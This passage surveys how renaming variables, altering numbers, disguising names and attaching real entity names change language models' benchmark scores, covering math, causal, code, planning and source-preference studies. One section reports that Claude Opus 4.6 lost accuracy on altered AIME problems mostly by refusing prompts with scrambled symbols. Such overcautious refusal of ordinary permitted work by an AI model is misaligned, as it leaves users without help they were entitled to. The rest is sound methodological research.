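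Hao and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures by comparing each model's solutions before and after renaming, after changing the new names back to the originals. Failed solutions shared fewer words with the model's original solution than successful ones did, which they call "self-inconsistency". Like the loss rate, this comparison lacks a baseline from repeated attempts at unchanged problems. A failed second attempt at an unchanged problem would probably also differ more from the first, successful attempt than a successful second attempt would.

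The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a correct solution, written with the new names. An expert's solution raised the share of recovered problems from 24% to about 40%, while the model's own earlier solution raised it only to about 30%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. If the models had failed only because they mixed up the names at the start, their own earlier work in the new names should have helped more.

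In a pilot that tested the names more directly, o3 solved 48 of 100 problems with garbled names, and 58 when the prompt suggested first changing the names back into clear symbols. The improvement is consistent with a binding problem, but a difference of this size could be chance. With a longer prompt that also asked for a written summary of the renaming, o3 solved only 53.

### When the setting changes too

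In the fifth version of the buoy problem, there is only one cone, half as high as the cylinder, and the flat bottom of the cylinder counts towards the surface area. The solution follows the same steps as before, but the best ratio *k* = *h*/*r* is now the root of

15*k*³ − 32*k*² + 96*k* − 128 = 0

which is about 1.55. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current models is carrying a plan for a proof into a new setting.

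For example, o3 correctly found the length of a curve between two points in an original problem from 1939. In the new version, which had a different curve and end points, it found the end points correctly but then calculated the straight-line distance between them.

The 10-point loss may exaggerate this weakness, because many of the new problems are harder. A model that compared the two versions without seeing any test results rated 487 of the 1,051 new versions harder, 537 equally difficult and 27 easier. On the 537, the average loss was 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most harmful kind of renaming. The models had solved only 21.5% of these problems in their original form, so their scores had less room to fall. Still, 17 of the 18 models did worse on the new versions, so an effect remains, though it is not much larger than that of renaming.

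### GSM-Symbolic and the size of the numbers

The best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), changed names and numbers together. It was based on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 new questions. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new questions than on the 100 originals. The researchers took this as evidence that language models reproduce patterns from their training data rather than reason logically.

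In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models, all of them open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their first objection is statistical. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of a few points may mean little. The 5,000 new questions are also less informative than they seem, because the 50 versions of each template tend to be easy or hard together.

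To allow for this, they fitted a *mixed-effects model* to the answers of each language model:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + *u*(template)

The term "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new one, so β₁ measures how much harder the new questions are. The term *u* adjusts for each template's difficulty, so one hard template doesn't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Refitting the model 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100 with repeats allowed, showed how uncertain β₁ was.

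Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change, so the results don't support a general claim about all language models. Eight is still too many to be chance, since 20 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. The other 12 models may also have been affected, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop.

The second objection is that the new questions contain larger numbers. The original study had stated that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift in the distribution, and added a measure of number size to their equation:

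log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + β₂ × γ + *u*(template)

Here γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, minus the average of that sum. A question containing 5, 12 and 300 has a sum of 0.70 + 1.08 + 2.48 = 4.26, and an extra digit in any of the numbers adds about 1. With γ in the equation, the difference between original and new questions was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for the difference in those four, although the remaining difference may not be zero.

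The researchers also changed the solved examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models did worse. Some examples had the model write a short Python program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. This removed the effect of large numbers in every case. For Microsoft's phi-2, it also removed the gap between original and new questions, which had persisted when the model answered in words, so arithmetic probably caused that model's gap.

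Google's gemma-2b improved for a different reason. Its gap persisted when the researchers only reworded the examples, but vanished when the examples first listed the known quantities under "Given" and the goal under "To find". This format does part of the binding for the model by stating which number belongs to which object. For two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They present all of these explanations as hypotheses because they observed only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

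An evaluator can separate the effect of new names from that of new numbers by making four versions of each problem: the original, one with new names, one with new numbers, and one with both. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the names alone. The new numbers should have as many digits as the old ones, so that the arithmetic is about as hard. In word problems, the new names are usually people's names, which may carry associations that a letter such as *x* does not.

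Drawing new numbers for a problem, unlike renaming its variables, usually makes a memorised answer wrong. Benchmarks such as VarBench and RV-Bench use this approach. However, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, a model that fails on the new numbers may have made an error in either reasoning or calculation.

### Definitions, disguises and formal proofs

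Golikov and colleagues changed the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the numbers or answers. Two of the changes test an ability similar to the one renaming tests, though none of the 13 is a plain renaming. In "Wrappers", the variable *p* might become "3(p)" and the word "number" might become "2(number)". In "Opposites", "most" is used to mean "least". In both, the prompt defines every substitution, so the model has to apply the definitions consistently while it solves the problem.

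All eight models handled these substitutions relatively well. They had more trouble when the researchers scrambled the text, for example by alternating the letters of two different problems. Qwen3-30B, an open reasoning model, solved no problems in that form. Averaged over all 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer prompts with scrambled symbols. Averaging over such different changes is a poor way to measure the effect of renaming, and counting refusals as wrong answers would make Claude look much worse at mathematics than it is.

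In a separate experiment, the same researchers put several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models did worse on the last one as the number of earlier problems increased. An evaluator who puts the original and renamed versions of a problem in the same prompt therefore risks measuring this effect too, and the model could copy its first solution.

Formal mathematics allows a stricter check that two versions are equivalent. Olejniczak and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 488 competition problems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, making 5,726 statements in total. They produced a verified proof that each rewritten statement is equivalent to the original. The model made changes such as expanding a square or reversing an equation, and in a fifth of the new versions it also renamed the variables and hypotheses. The results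 combine these with the rest, so they measure sensitivity to rewriting in general.

Every model that Olejniczak and colleagues tested did worse on a randomly chosen rewritten version than on the original. With eight attempts per problem and no extended reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 fell from 78.4% to 71.1% on one half of the collection and from 61.7% to 59.7% on the other. Developers use the first half to choose between versions of a model, and the researchers suspect that this made the model more dependent on that half's wording. Models that reasoned at length before writing a proof generally lost less, but they also did better on the originals.

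*MathAdv* (2026), another test of theorem proving, had experts reword problems by hand without changing the mathematics. It counts the problems that models gain through the rewording as well as those they lose, whereas the PutnamGAP loss rate counts only losses. Most models lost more problems than they gained, and two, Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1, lost several and gained none. Chance would normally produce some gains too, so this pattern is better evidence of a real effect than a count of losses alone, although the number of problems was small.

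Because Lean can check every proof, a user can also solve more problems by splitting attempts among several versions, although the model remains just as sensitive to wording. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of proving one version and no chance of proving the other. Eight attempts on a randomly chosen version have a 42% chance of producing a proof. Four attempts on each have a 59% chance, since one valid proof is enough. When Olejniczak and colleagues divided 64 attempts among eight versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 68.8% of the second half of the collection, compared with 66.8% when it used all 64 on the original.

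### Recognising a problem by its structure

A model that does equally well after renaming may still have memorised the problem. The buoy still consists of a cylinder and two cones, and the question still asks for the greatest volume at a fixed surface area. A model that has seen the problem can recognise it from this description, recall the solution and write it out with the new names, just as it may recognise a company from its accounts after an evaluator has removed the name. Some models can also undo a renaming without being told to, as those that changed "coefalpha" back into *a* did.

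PutnamGAP allows a rough comparison between more and less widely available problems, because 518 of its 1,051 problems were already in another public benchmark, Putnam-AXIOM. Renaming lowered the average score by 2.7 points on these 518 problems and by 1.8 points on the others. Memorised wording could explain the difference, but so could a higher starting score on the 518, which would leave more room for a fall. Neither figure measures whether the models recognised some problems by their structure.

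New numbers make it harder for a model to repeat a memorised answer, but it can still apply a memorised method. A new setting, as in the fifth version of the buoy problem, makes the method harder to recognise but also changes the difficulty. Hao and colleagues can generate more versions of this kind after a model's training has ended, so those versions can't have been in its training data. The original problem may still have been, so an evaluator who wants to rule out recognition altogether needs problems that nobody had published in any form before the training ended.

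## Descriptive names as prior knowledge in data, code and planning tasks

A descriptive name, unlike a single letter in an algebra problem, gives evidence about what it refers to. Removing the name takes away this evidence along with any bias, so a lower score may mean that the model relied too heavily on the name, or only that the task has become harder.

### Predicting numbers from a few examples

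In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much names help a model predict numbers. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 scientific tables covering subjects such as steel structures, teeth and bicycle hire. Each prompt contained up to 100 complete rows as examples, followed by a row with one missing value that the model had to supply without extended reasoning.

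One of their measures of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Perfect predictions have an R² of 1. Predicting the mean every time gives 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

With five examples, adding the correct names raised the median R² from 0.003 to 0.346. With 100 examples, it raised the median by only 0.04, because the models could learn most of the relation from the numbers. Correct names alone were not enough for accurate predictions, as the median R² with no examples was −0.335.

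The researchers also altered the names or the values, again with five examples.

| What the prompt contained | Gain in median R² over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Correct names on the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

For the second row, the researchers multiplied each column by an undisclosed factor, which made its values at least five times too large or too small. About two thirds of the gain remained, so the names did more than indicate how large the values should be. The third row shows the effect of shuffling column headings as an evaluator might shuffle option letters. The prompt still revealed the subject of the table, but this helped the models little once the headings no longer matched the columns.

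*LLM-ACES* (2026) reports a similar loss when a model searches for the equations behind a set of measurements. Replacing the names of the systems and their variables with labels such as x0 and x1 made the search significantly harder. The paper treats the anonymised version as the more faithful test because a model can't simply recall a famous equation from its name. That is reasonable if the aim is to test discovery from numbers alone, but a physicist who knows that the measurements come from a pendulum would legitimately use that fact.

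### When the names contradict the examples

In an ordinary table, the names and the examples indicate the same relation, so it is hard to tell which a model is following. Ma and colleagues separated the two with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. In one, the deflection of a beam (how far it bends under a load) is inversely proportional to its width and to the cube of its depth. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep therefore bends a quarter as far as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. Every example in the prompt had equal width and depth, so the numbers fitted the formula equally well with width and depth swapped, and only the names indicated which dimension had the larger effect.

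The models then predicted the deflection of beams with unequal sides, *u* and *v*, in both orders. Ma and colleagues compared the two predictions:

score = log[prediction(u, v) / prediction(v, u)] / log[formula(u, v) / formula(v, u)]

The score is 1 if the predictions follow the original formula, −1 if they follow the exchanged one, and 0 if the model treats both sides alike. For the beam, the median score was 0.95 with the names in their original places, −0.82 with the names exchanged, and 0 with neutral descriptions. Exchanging the names changed the median from positive to negative in all 25 tasks.

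An evaluator who randomised these names and averaged the scores would get a result near 0, and might conclude that the models had no prior knowledge of beams. Randomising names cancels the effect of a descriptive name whether that effect is a bias or correct knowledge. To measure the knowledge, the evaluator has to compare each prediction with the formula that the names in that prompt imply. In this comparison, 79% of the predictions were closer to the implied formula than to the exchanged one.

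In 12 of the tasks, the researchers replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. As the number of contradicting examples rose from none to five, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 with neutral descriptions and from 0.89 to −0.24 with the original names.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which a model starts with a *prior*, its confidence before seeing the evidence, and revises it with each new piece of evidence. Suppose a model that sees the names starts with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the original formula, and each contradicting example halves those odds. Without the names, the odds start at 1 to 1. If the prediction is an average of the two formulas, weighted by their probabilities, the score is twice the probability of the original formula, minus 1.

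| Contradicting examples | Odds with names | Score | Odds without names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 1 | 0.88 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.78 | 1 to 2 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.60 | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 1 to 8 | −0.78 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 to 16 | −0.88 |
| 5 | 1 to 2 | −0.33 | 1 to 32 | −0.94 |

These invented numbers come fairly close to the measured scores at both ends. In log-odds, the names add a fixed amount and each contradicting example subtracts a fixed amount. The favoured label in the bus example also added a fixed amount, so the arithmetic is the same for a justified prior and a bias.

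To test this reading, Ma and colleagues gave the models 20 examples and varied how many contradicted the names, up to all 20. They fitted the Bayesian formula to the results with five or fewer contradictions, then used it to predict how much influence the names would keep with 8, 12, 16 and 20. For four of the five models, the correlation between predicted and actual influence was between 0.87 and 0.997. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here, because there are only four points and the influence falls as the contradictions increase. They also checked whether the formula's errors were larger than noise would produce, and could not reject the formula for any model.

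DeepSeek-V3.2 fitted worst, with scores that differed from the predictions by 0.40 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, names accounted for only 4% of its predictions in the five-example experiment, compared with 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. A strong prior made Gemini more accurate when the examples were ambiguous but slower to adjust to examples that broke the rule. In a task about soil strength, the median score across the five models stayed at 1.00 even when all five examples contradicted the names.

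### Causal questions

A model can answer a causal question from the names alone. If a prompt includes a table of data and asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, the model can say yes without using the table. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević and colleagues argued that language models repeat causal facts from their training text instead of working out causes.

Models may also have memorised the tests. Researchers often test causal discovery, which means working out from data which variables affect which, on a small number of published networks. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a check in which gpt-5-nano had to list the arrows in several of these networks from the networks' names alone. Its answer for the ASIA network was almost perfect, but for another network it got only 2 of 15 arrows right. Memorisation of one benchmark is therefore little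 evidence that a model has memorised another.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar check, giving models part of a network and asking them to complete it. It treats success as strong evidence of memorisation. This inference is convincing when a model reproduces a large network exactly, but less so when it adds a single missing arrow from smoking to lung disease, which it could do from general knowledge.

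Renaming a benchmark's variables doesn't necessarily hide what they mean. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) changed the variable names and found that many networks became much harder to identify. But when Claude Opus 4.5 rated how much the prompts revealed about causes, it gave ALARM, a patient-monitoring network, 4 out of 10 with either set of names. A model's ratings are only a rough guide. The paper recommends using names chosen specifically to remove causal clues.

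*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) takes causal problems that psychologists had given to 48 students and replaces the meaningful variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". The prompt still explains that two causes can produce the same effect and asks for a probability from 0 to 100. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions shows how much real-world associations affect its judgement.

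In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) train and test models on causal systems whose variables have four-letter nonsense names. The prompt contains every rule of the system, and the model has to work out what would happen if one variable changed. Removing the names' meaning therefore doesn't remove any evidence the model needs. Training on such systems also improved the models' answers about medical systems not seen in training. This suggests that they learned something about following causal rules that didn't depend on familiar words.

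Another approach is to make the names misleading. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) generates stories that defy common sense, such as one where the ability to swim affects study habits and exam scores. Models can still answer questions about these stories by following the stated rules, but are likely to go wrong if they rely on common sense.

With enough data, the names may make no difference to the final result. *CausalGuard* (2026) combines a language model's initial guesses about a causal network with a statistical analysis. Replacing the variable names with V1 to V25 made the guesses less informative, but the error of the final estimate was 0.903 with either set of names, because 672 rows of data outweighed the guesses. This result shows that the combined system is robust to renaming, but not that the language model can infer causes from data. It is consistent with the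 small gain from names that Ma and colleagues found with 100 examples.

### Names in computer code

Renaming a program's variables consistently doesn't change how it runs, but it may change how a model reads it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) compared the original names with placeholders such as "var0" and with misleading names taken from an unrelated program. The researchers renamed only what was defined within each piece of code, because renaming a function defined elsewhere can break the program.

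In one task, the model had to say whether a description matched a piece of code. In another, it had to choose between the correct description and the description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, matching | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, choosing | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
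| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, matching | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, choosing | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, matching | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, choosing | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

Placeholders lowered accuracy in the matching task but had almost no effect when the models chose between two descriptions. The matching losses came almost entirely from rejecting correct descriptions, so the placeholders seem to have made the models more reluctant to accept a description, rather than unable to understand the code. Misleading names lowered accuracy in both tasks, and in the choice task they made the models more likely to pick the description that fitted the names.

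Names mattered much less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, was clear from how the program used them, and asked three models to identify each variable's type. GPT-4o mini was right for 82.6% of the variables with their original names, 79.5% with placeholders and 84.9% with names that suggested the wrong type. Neither kind of replacement name changed any of the three models' accuracy significantly.

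Other questions can't be answered without names. A function that multiplies hours by an hourly rate computes a wage. If an evaluator randomises its names, the code still shows the multiplication but not its purpose. *When Names Disappear* (2025) makes this distinction between what a program does and what its author intended. A model that describes the renamed function as "multiplies two numbers" is correct, but a grader who expects the word "wage" would mark it down.

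Shen and colleagues tested old models, but newer ones can also follow misleading names. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 make deliberately obscured code readable, and found that the model kept wrong but plausible names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led reasoning models to make more high-confidence errors. Misleading names are therefore worse than placeholders for anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

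### Planning puzzles with disguised actions

Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. A robot can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another or unstack it, but it can only move a block with nothing on top (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). Mystery Blocksworld, part of the PlanBench collection of planning tests, replaces the action names with unrelated words such as "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". The prompt still states when each action is possible and what it changes, so the solution is the same apart from the names.

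Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, note that some early models couldn't solve a single planning task when the names in it were disguised. They tested later models on 360 new problems from eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, and replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. A program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

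| Model or planner | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that does not use the meanings of words, so its unchanged score confirms that the renamed problems are equivalent to the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it without meaningful names, but needed considerably more reasoning to do so.

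In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. With randomised names, it solved seven fewer puzzles in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much more on the kinds it didn't recognise. The equal drops don't prove that recognition gave no help, because the two groups contained different puzzles.

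Scores on Mystery Blocksworld vary greatly between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5.4 when the models wrote the plans themselves. GPT-5.4 also solved only 21.3% of the problems in Depots, a puzzle about moving crates that keeps its ordinary names, so the disguise may not be the main reason for its low score. When GPT-5.4 instead translated the disguised problems into a formal language and a conventional planner solved them, the success rate was 100%. GPT-5.4 could therefore work out the rules despite the strange words, and its difficulty seems to have been finding a plan. Another language model graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, which is less reliable than running each plan through a checker.

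To isolate the effect of names, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 27 problems with the original names, 19 when half of the names were meaningless and 16 when all of them were. It never refused, and most of the additional failures were actions that were written incorrectly or impossible at that point in the plan. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were only 40 problems.

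The words in Mystery Blocksworld also have meanings of their own. "Attack" suggests something different from picking up a block, so a model has to ignore the wrong meaning as well as learn the right one. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 20 sets of names, ranging from random letters such as "tltezi" to words such as "open", "close", "connect" and "disconnect", which partly fit the real actions. Using several sets shows whether a failure comes from losing the original names or from the associations of one particular replacement.

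### Hash-like strings in place of loaded words

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked people whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Many chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

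Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, gave four models a similar problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in a café. The models had to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The researchers then replaced the suggestive words with hash-like strings, so the first option became "X is b321". Each word had its own string, so the prompt could refer to it again.

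The models gave 0 correct answers out of 80 with the ordinary words. With the strings, they gave 13 out of 40 when the prompt included neutral descriptions such as "type of occupation", and 14 out of 40 when it didn't. The improvement is statistically significant, but both scores are below the roughly 20 out of 40 expected from choosing at random.

Individual models also changed abruptly in ways the totals don't show. GPT-4 was right in all ten trials with the neutral descriptions and in only one without them, while Gemini was right in none with them and all ten without them. Llama 2 was never right. The correct option came first in every version, so position bias could explain some of these changes. Even with the stereotype hidden, Gemini committed the conjunction fallacy, justifying one wrong answer by saying that the extra string suggested a more specific detail, which made it more likely.

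When Chadimová and colleagues presented the description as a table, five models gave 11 correct answers out of 50 with ordinary words and 32 with strings. Adding two lines to the prompt about how the hidden words might be related reduced the score with strings to 14. Mixtral, an open model, was right in seven of ten trials both with ordinary words and with strings alone, but in none with the two added lines.

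The strings had mixed effects in a counting task too. The models received a table of four animals and their traits, and had to list every combination of traits that appeared at least twice. Llama 3.1 405B found 194 of the 235 correct combinations with the real words and 230 with the strings. But with the strings it also listed more combinations that weren't in the table, and its completely correct answers fell from seven to five out of 25. GPT-4o found 213 correct combinations with the real words and 225 with the strings, and listed about the same number of combinations that weren't in the table with both.

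Reasoning sometimes corrected the fallacy even when the prompt kept its original words. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking answered the café problem correctly in all ten trials and o3-mini in six. A model that sees the original words can still use the description if a later question depends on it, but a model that sees only "cdf14" cannot.

### Deciding what the test should measure

Before changing a descriptive name, an evaluator has to decide whether using its meaning is part of the ability that the test should measure.

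If a test isn't meant to measure how well a model uses prior knowledge from descriptive names, as when the task is to trace a program or solve a disguised puzzle, the evaluator can replace the names with arbitrary labels and draw new ones for each trial, as long as the prompt still defines everything the solver needs.

If a test is meant to measure how well a model predicts a new material's strength from five measurements, the measurements' correct names belong in the prompt. Running the test again without the names shows how much they contributed. Whether to mask a company's name in a financial report also depends on what the test is meant to measure.

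An evaluator may also want to test whether a model will rely on surprising data. This requires some prompts with names that contradict the examples, and the evaluator should report those results separately. Averaging them with the results for the correct names would cancel the effect the test was meant to measure.

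## Names of real people, companies and places

Shuffling option letters doesn't cancel the effect of a model's associations with a real company, because the company's name stays with its option. Suppose a city asks a model to compare bids for new buses from Volvo and Scania, and an evaluator swaps the letters A and B in half the trials. Both bids then get the model's favoured letter equally often. But Volvo's bid has Volvo's name on it in every trial, so whatever the model learned about Volvo in training can still affect the comparison.

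### The entity term

In the earlier model of a biased choice, *d* was the preference for one option's content and *b* the bias towards a label, both in log-odds. Let *e* be the advantage that Volvo's name gives a bid over Scania's name. The log-odds of Volvo's bid are then

d + e + b when Volvo's bid has the favoured letter

d + e − b when Scania's bid has it

Their average is *d* + *e*, because averaging cancels the effect of the letter but not the effect of the name. More trials won't separate *e* from *d*.

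To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the content, the evaluator has to swap the names, so that the model also sees Volvo's bid under Scania's name and Scania's under Volvo's. Suppose Volvo's bid is slightly worse (*d* = −0.5), Volvo's name adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever bid carries it, and the model has no letter bias. Volvo's bid then wins 73.1% of the trials under its own name, so an evaluator who shuffled only the letters would record a clear preference for the worse bid. Under Scania's name, the same bid wins 11.9%. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1 and −2. Their average, −0.5, is the effect of the content, and half their difference, 1.5, is the effect of the name.

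Exchanging the names in two texts works only if each text makes sense with either name. A bid that describes Volvo's factory in Gothenburg would be false if the name were changed to Scania. The calculation also assumes that a name has the same effect on how the model judges both texts, which is often untrue.

What to do about *e* depends on the aim of the test.

| Aim | What the evaluator does with the names | What the evaluator compares |
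|---|---|---|
| Measure the model's attitude to a company or person | Keeps them, and shuffles letters and order | How often each name wins when the texts are equivalent |
| Measure its judgement of a text, whoever wrote it | Exchanges them between the texts, or masks them | How often each text wins, averaged over the names |
| Measure its bias between groups of people | Draws several names per group and puts them all on the same texts | The averages for the groups |

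### News outlets, journals and shops

Khan, Amani and colleagues measured *e* for well-known sources in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026). They tested 12 mostly small models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, from six providers. The sources were news outlets, research journals and conferences, and 70 online shopping platforms. In one type of test, they asked the model directly which source was better. In the other, they showed it two items with the same meaning, attributed to different sources, and asked it to choose one, for example the news story with the higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the items.

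Several models had strong preferences among the sources, and these models tended to rank the sources similarly. Larger models generally had stronger preferences. A model's direct answers often differed from its choices in the indirect test, so an evaluator can't replace the indirect test with a direct question about the brand.

The value of a name also depended on the text. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. Best Buy, an American electronics chain, won 97% with electronics and 51% with groceries. These associations are sensible, but they mean that *e* varies by topic for the same source. It also varied with how the prompt identified the source. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its name, but in 53% when the prompt used its handle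 on the social network X.

In a more realistic test, for each of 3,855 events, the models chose among three published articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers balanced the order of the articles. They hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would still choose a right-leaning article if it carried one of those outlets' names. A study that showed only the original names could have wrongly attributed part of this preference to the articles' political content.

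Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Instructions worked better in a test with Amazon sellers. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. But few people know these sellers by name, so the model had little brand preference to overcome. The result doesn't show that a similar instruction would work against a preference for a famous newspaper.

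A preference for a source can be reasonable, since a reader who can't check the facts in a news story has some reason to trust a newspaper with a good record. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. Either way, the newspaper's reputation is a confounder for an evaluator who wants to know how well a model judges the writing itself.

### Stored facts and shortcuts

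Some questions are about the entities themselves, so exchanging their names would make no sense. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used questions of the form "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?", covering ten attributes, including city population and building height. The researchers used six wordings for each pair, each in both orders. They also asked the models for the numbers, such as each river's length, to find out whether a wrong choice came from a lack of knowledge.

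The ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, would have been right substantially more often if they had chosen by comparing the numbers they gave. Some of the smaller models gave more accurate numbers than much larger ones but still made worse choices.

Lehmann and colleagues looked for shortcuts that could explain this. A model might pick the more popular entity, the one in a certain position, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words such as "longest". These clues are hard to separate from knowledge, because the tallest mountain is also the most famous. They therefore selected comparisons so that each of the three clues, and the model's own numbers, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. All 16 combinations of these four signals were equally common.

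They then divided each model's accuracy when a clue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the clue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the clue made no difference. Order had the largest effect in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. For the model's own numbers, it rose with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models. These larger models also relied on their numbers more when the numbers were accurate or far apart, which the smallest models hardly did.

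Presenting each pair in both orders balances the effect of order, but the Nile is more famous than most rivers wherever it appears in the question. An evaluator can't randomise its fame but can choose pairs so that the more famous entity is the right answer half the time. A model that always picks the more famous entity then scores 50%.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but didn't eliminate the inconsistency. In many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it recalled any numbers.

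### First names with a famous bearer

A first name can bring in a real person even when the prompt is about someone else. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) studied this in early language models in *You are grounded!*. Given only the word "Donald", GPT-2 XL assigned a 70.8% probability to "Trump" as the next word. This rose to 99.0% when the preceding text mentioned a CNN report, and was still 34.1% when it introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The model's continuations of "Donald is a" were also more negative than those for most other names.

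The effect depended on the training data. The original GPT, which OpenAI trained on fiction, was the least likely to complete a first name with the surname of someone in the news.

Such associations could change answers to unrelated questions. The researchers gave models short passages about two people, asked a question, and then swapped the names. RoBERTa-large, trained to answer questions about a text, changed its prediction in 9.8% of cases on average, and in 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary. A version trained on WinoGrande, whose examples use names that don't refer to anyone in particular, changed its prediction in only 2.5% of cases. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

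In mathematics problems, where names should make no difference, *MGSM-Pro* (2026) varies names and numbers separately and together in nine languages, using culturally relevant names. *GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) changes only the numbers, so its results are not evidence about personal names. The "identity" in its title is mathematical, because the paper replaces numbers with equivalent but less obvious expressions, just as 12 can be written as √144. General-purpose models did significantly worse with these changes, while models specialised in mathematics kept most of their accuracy.

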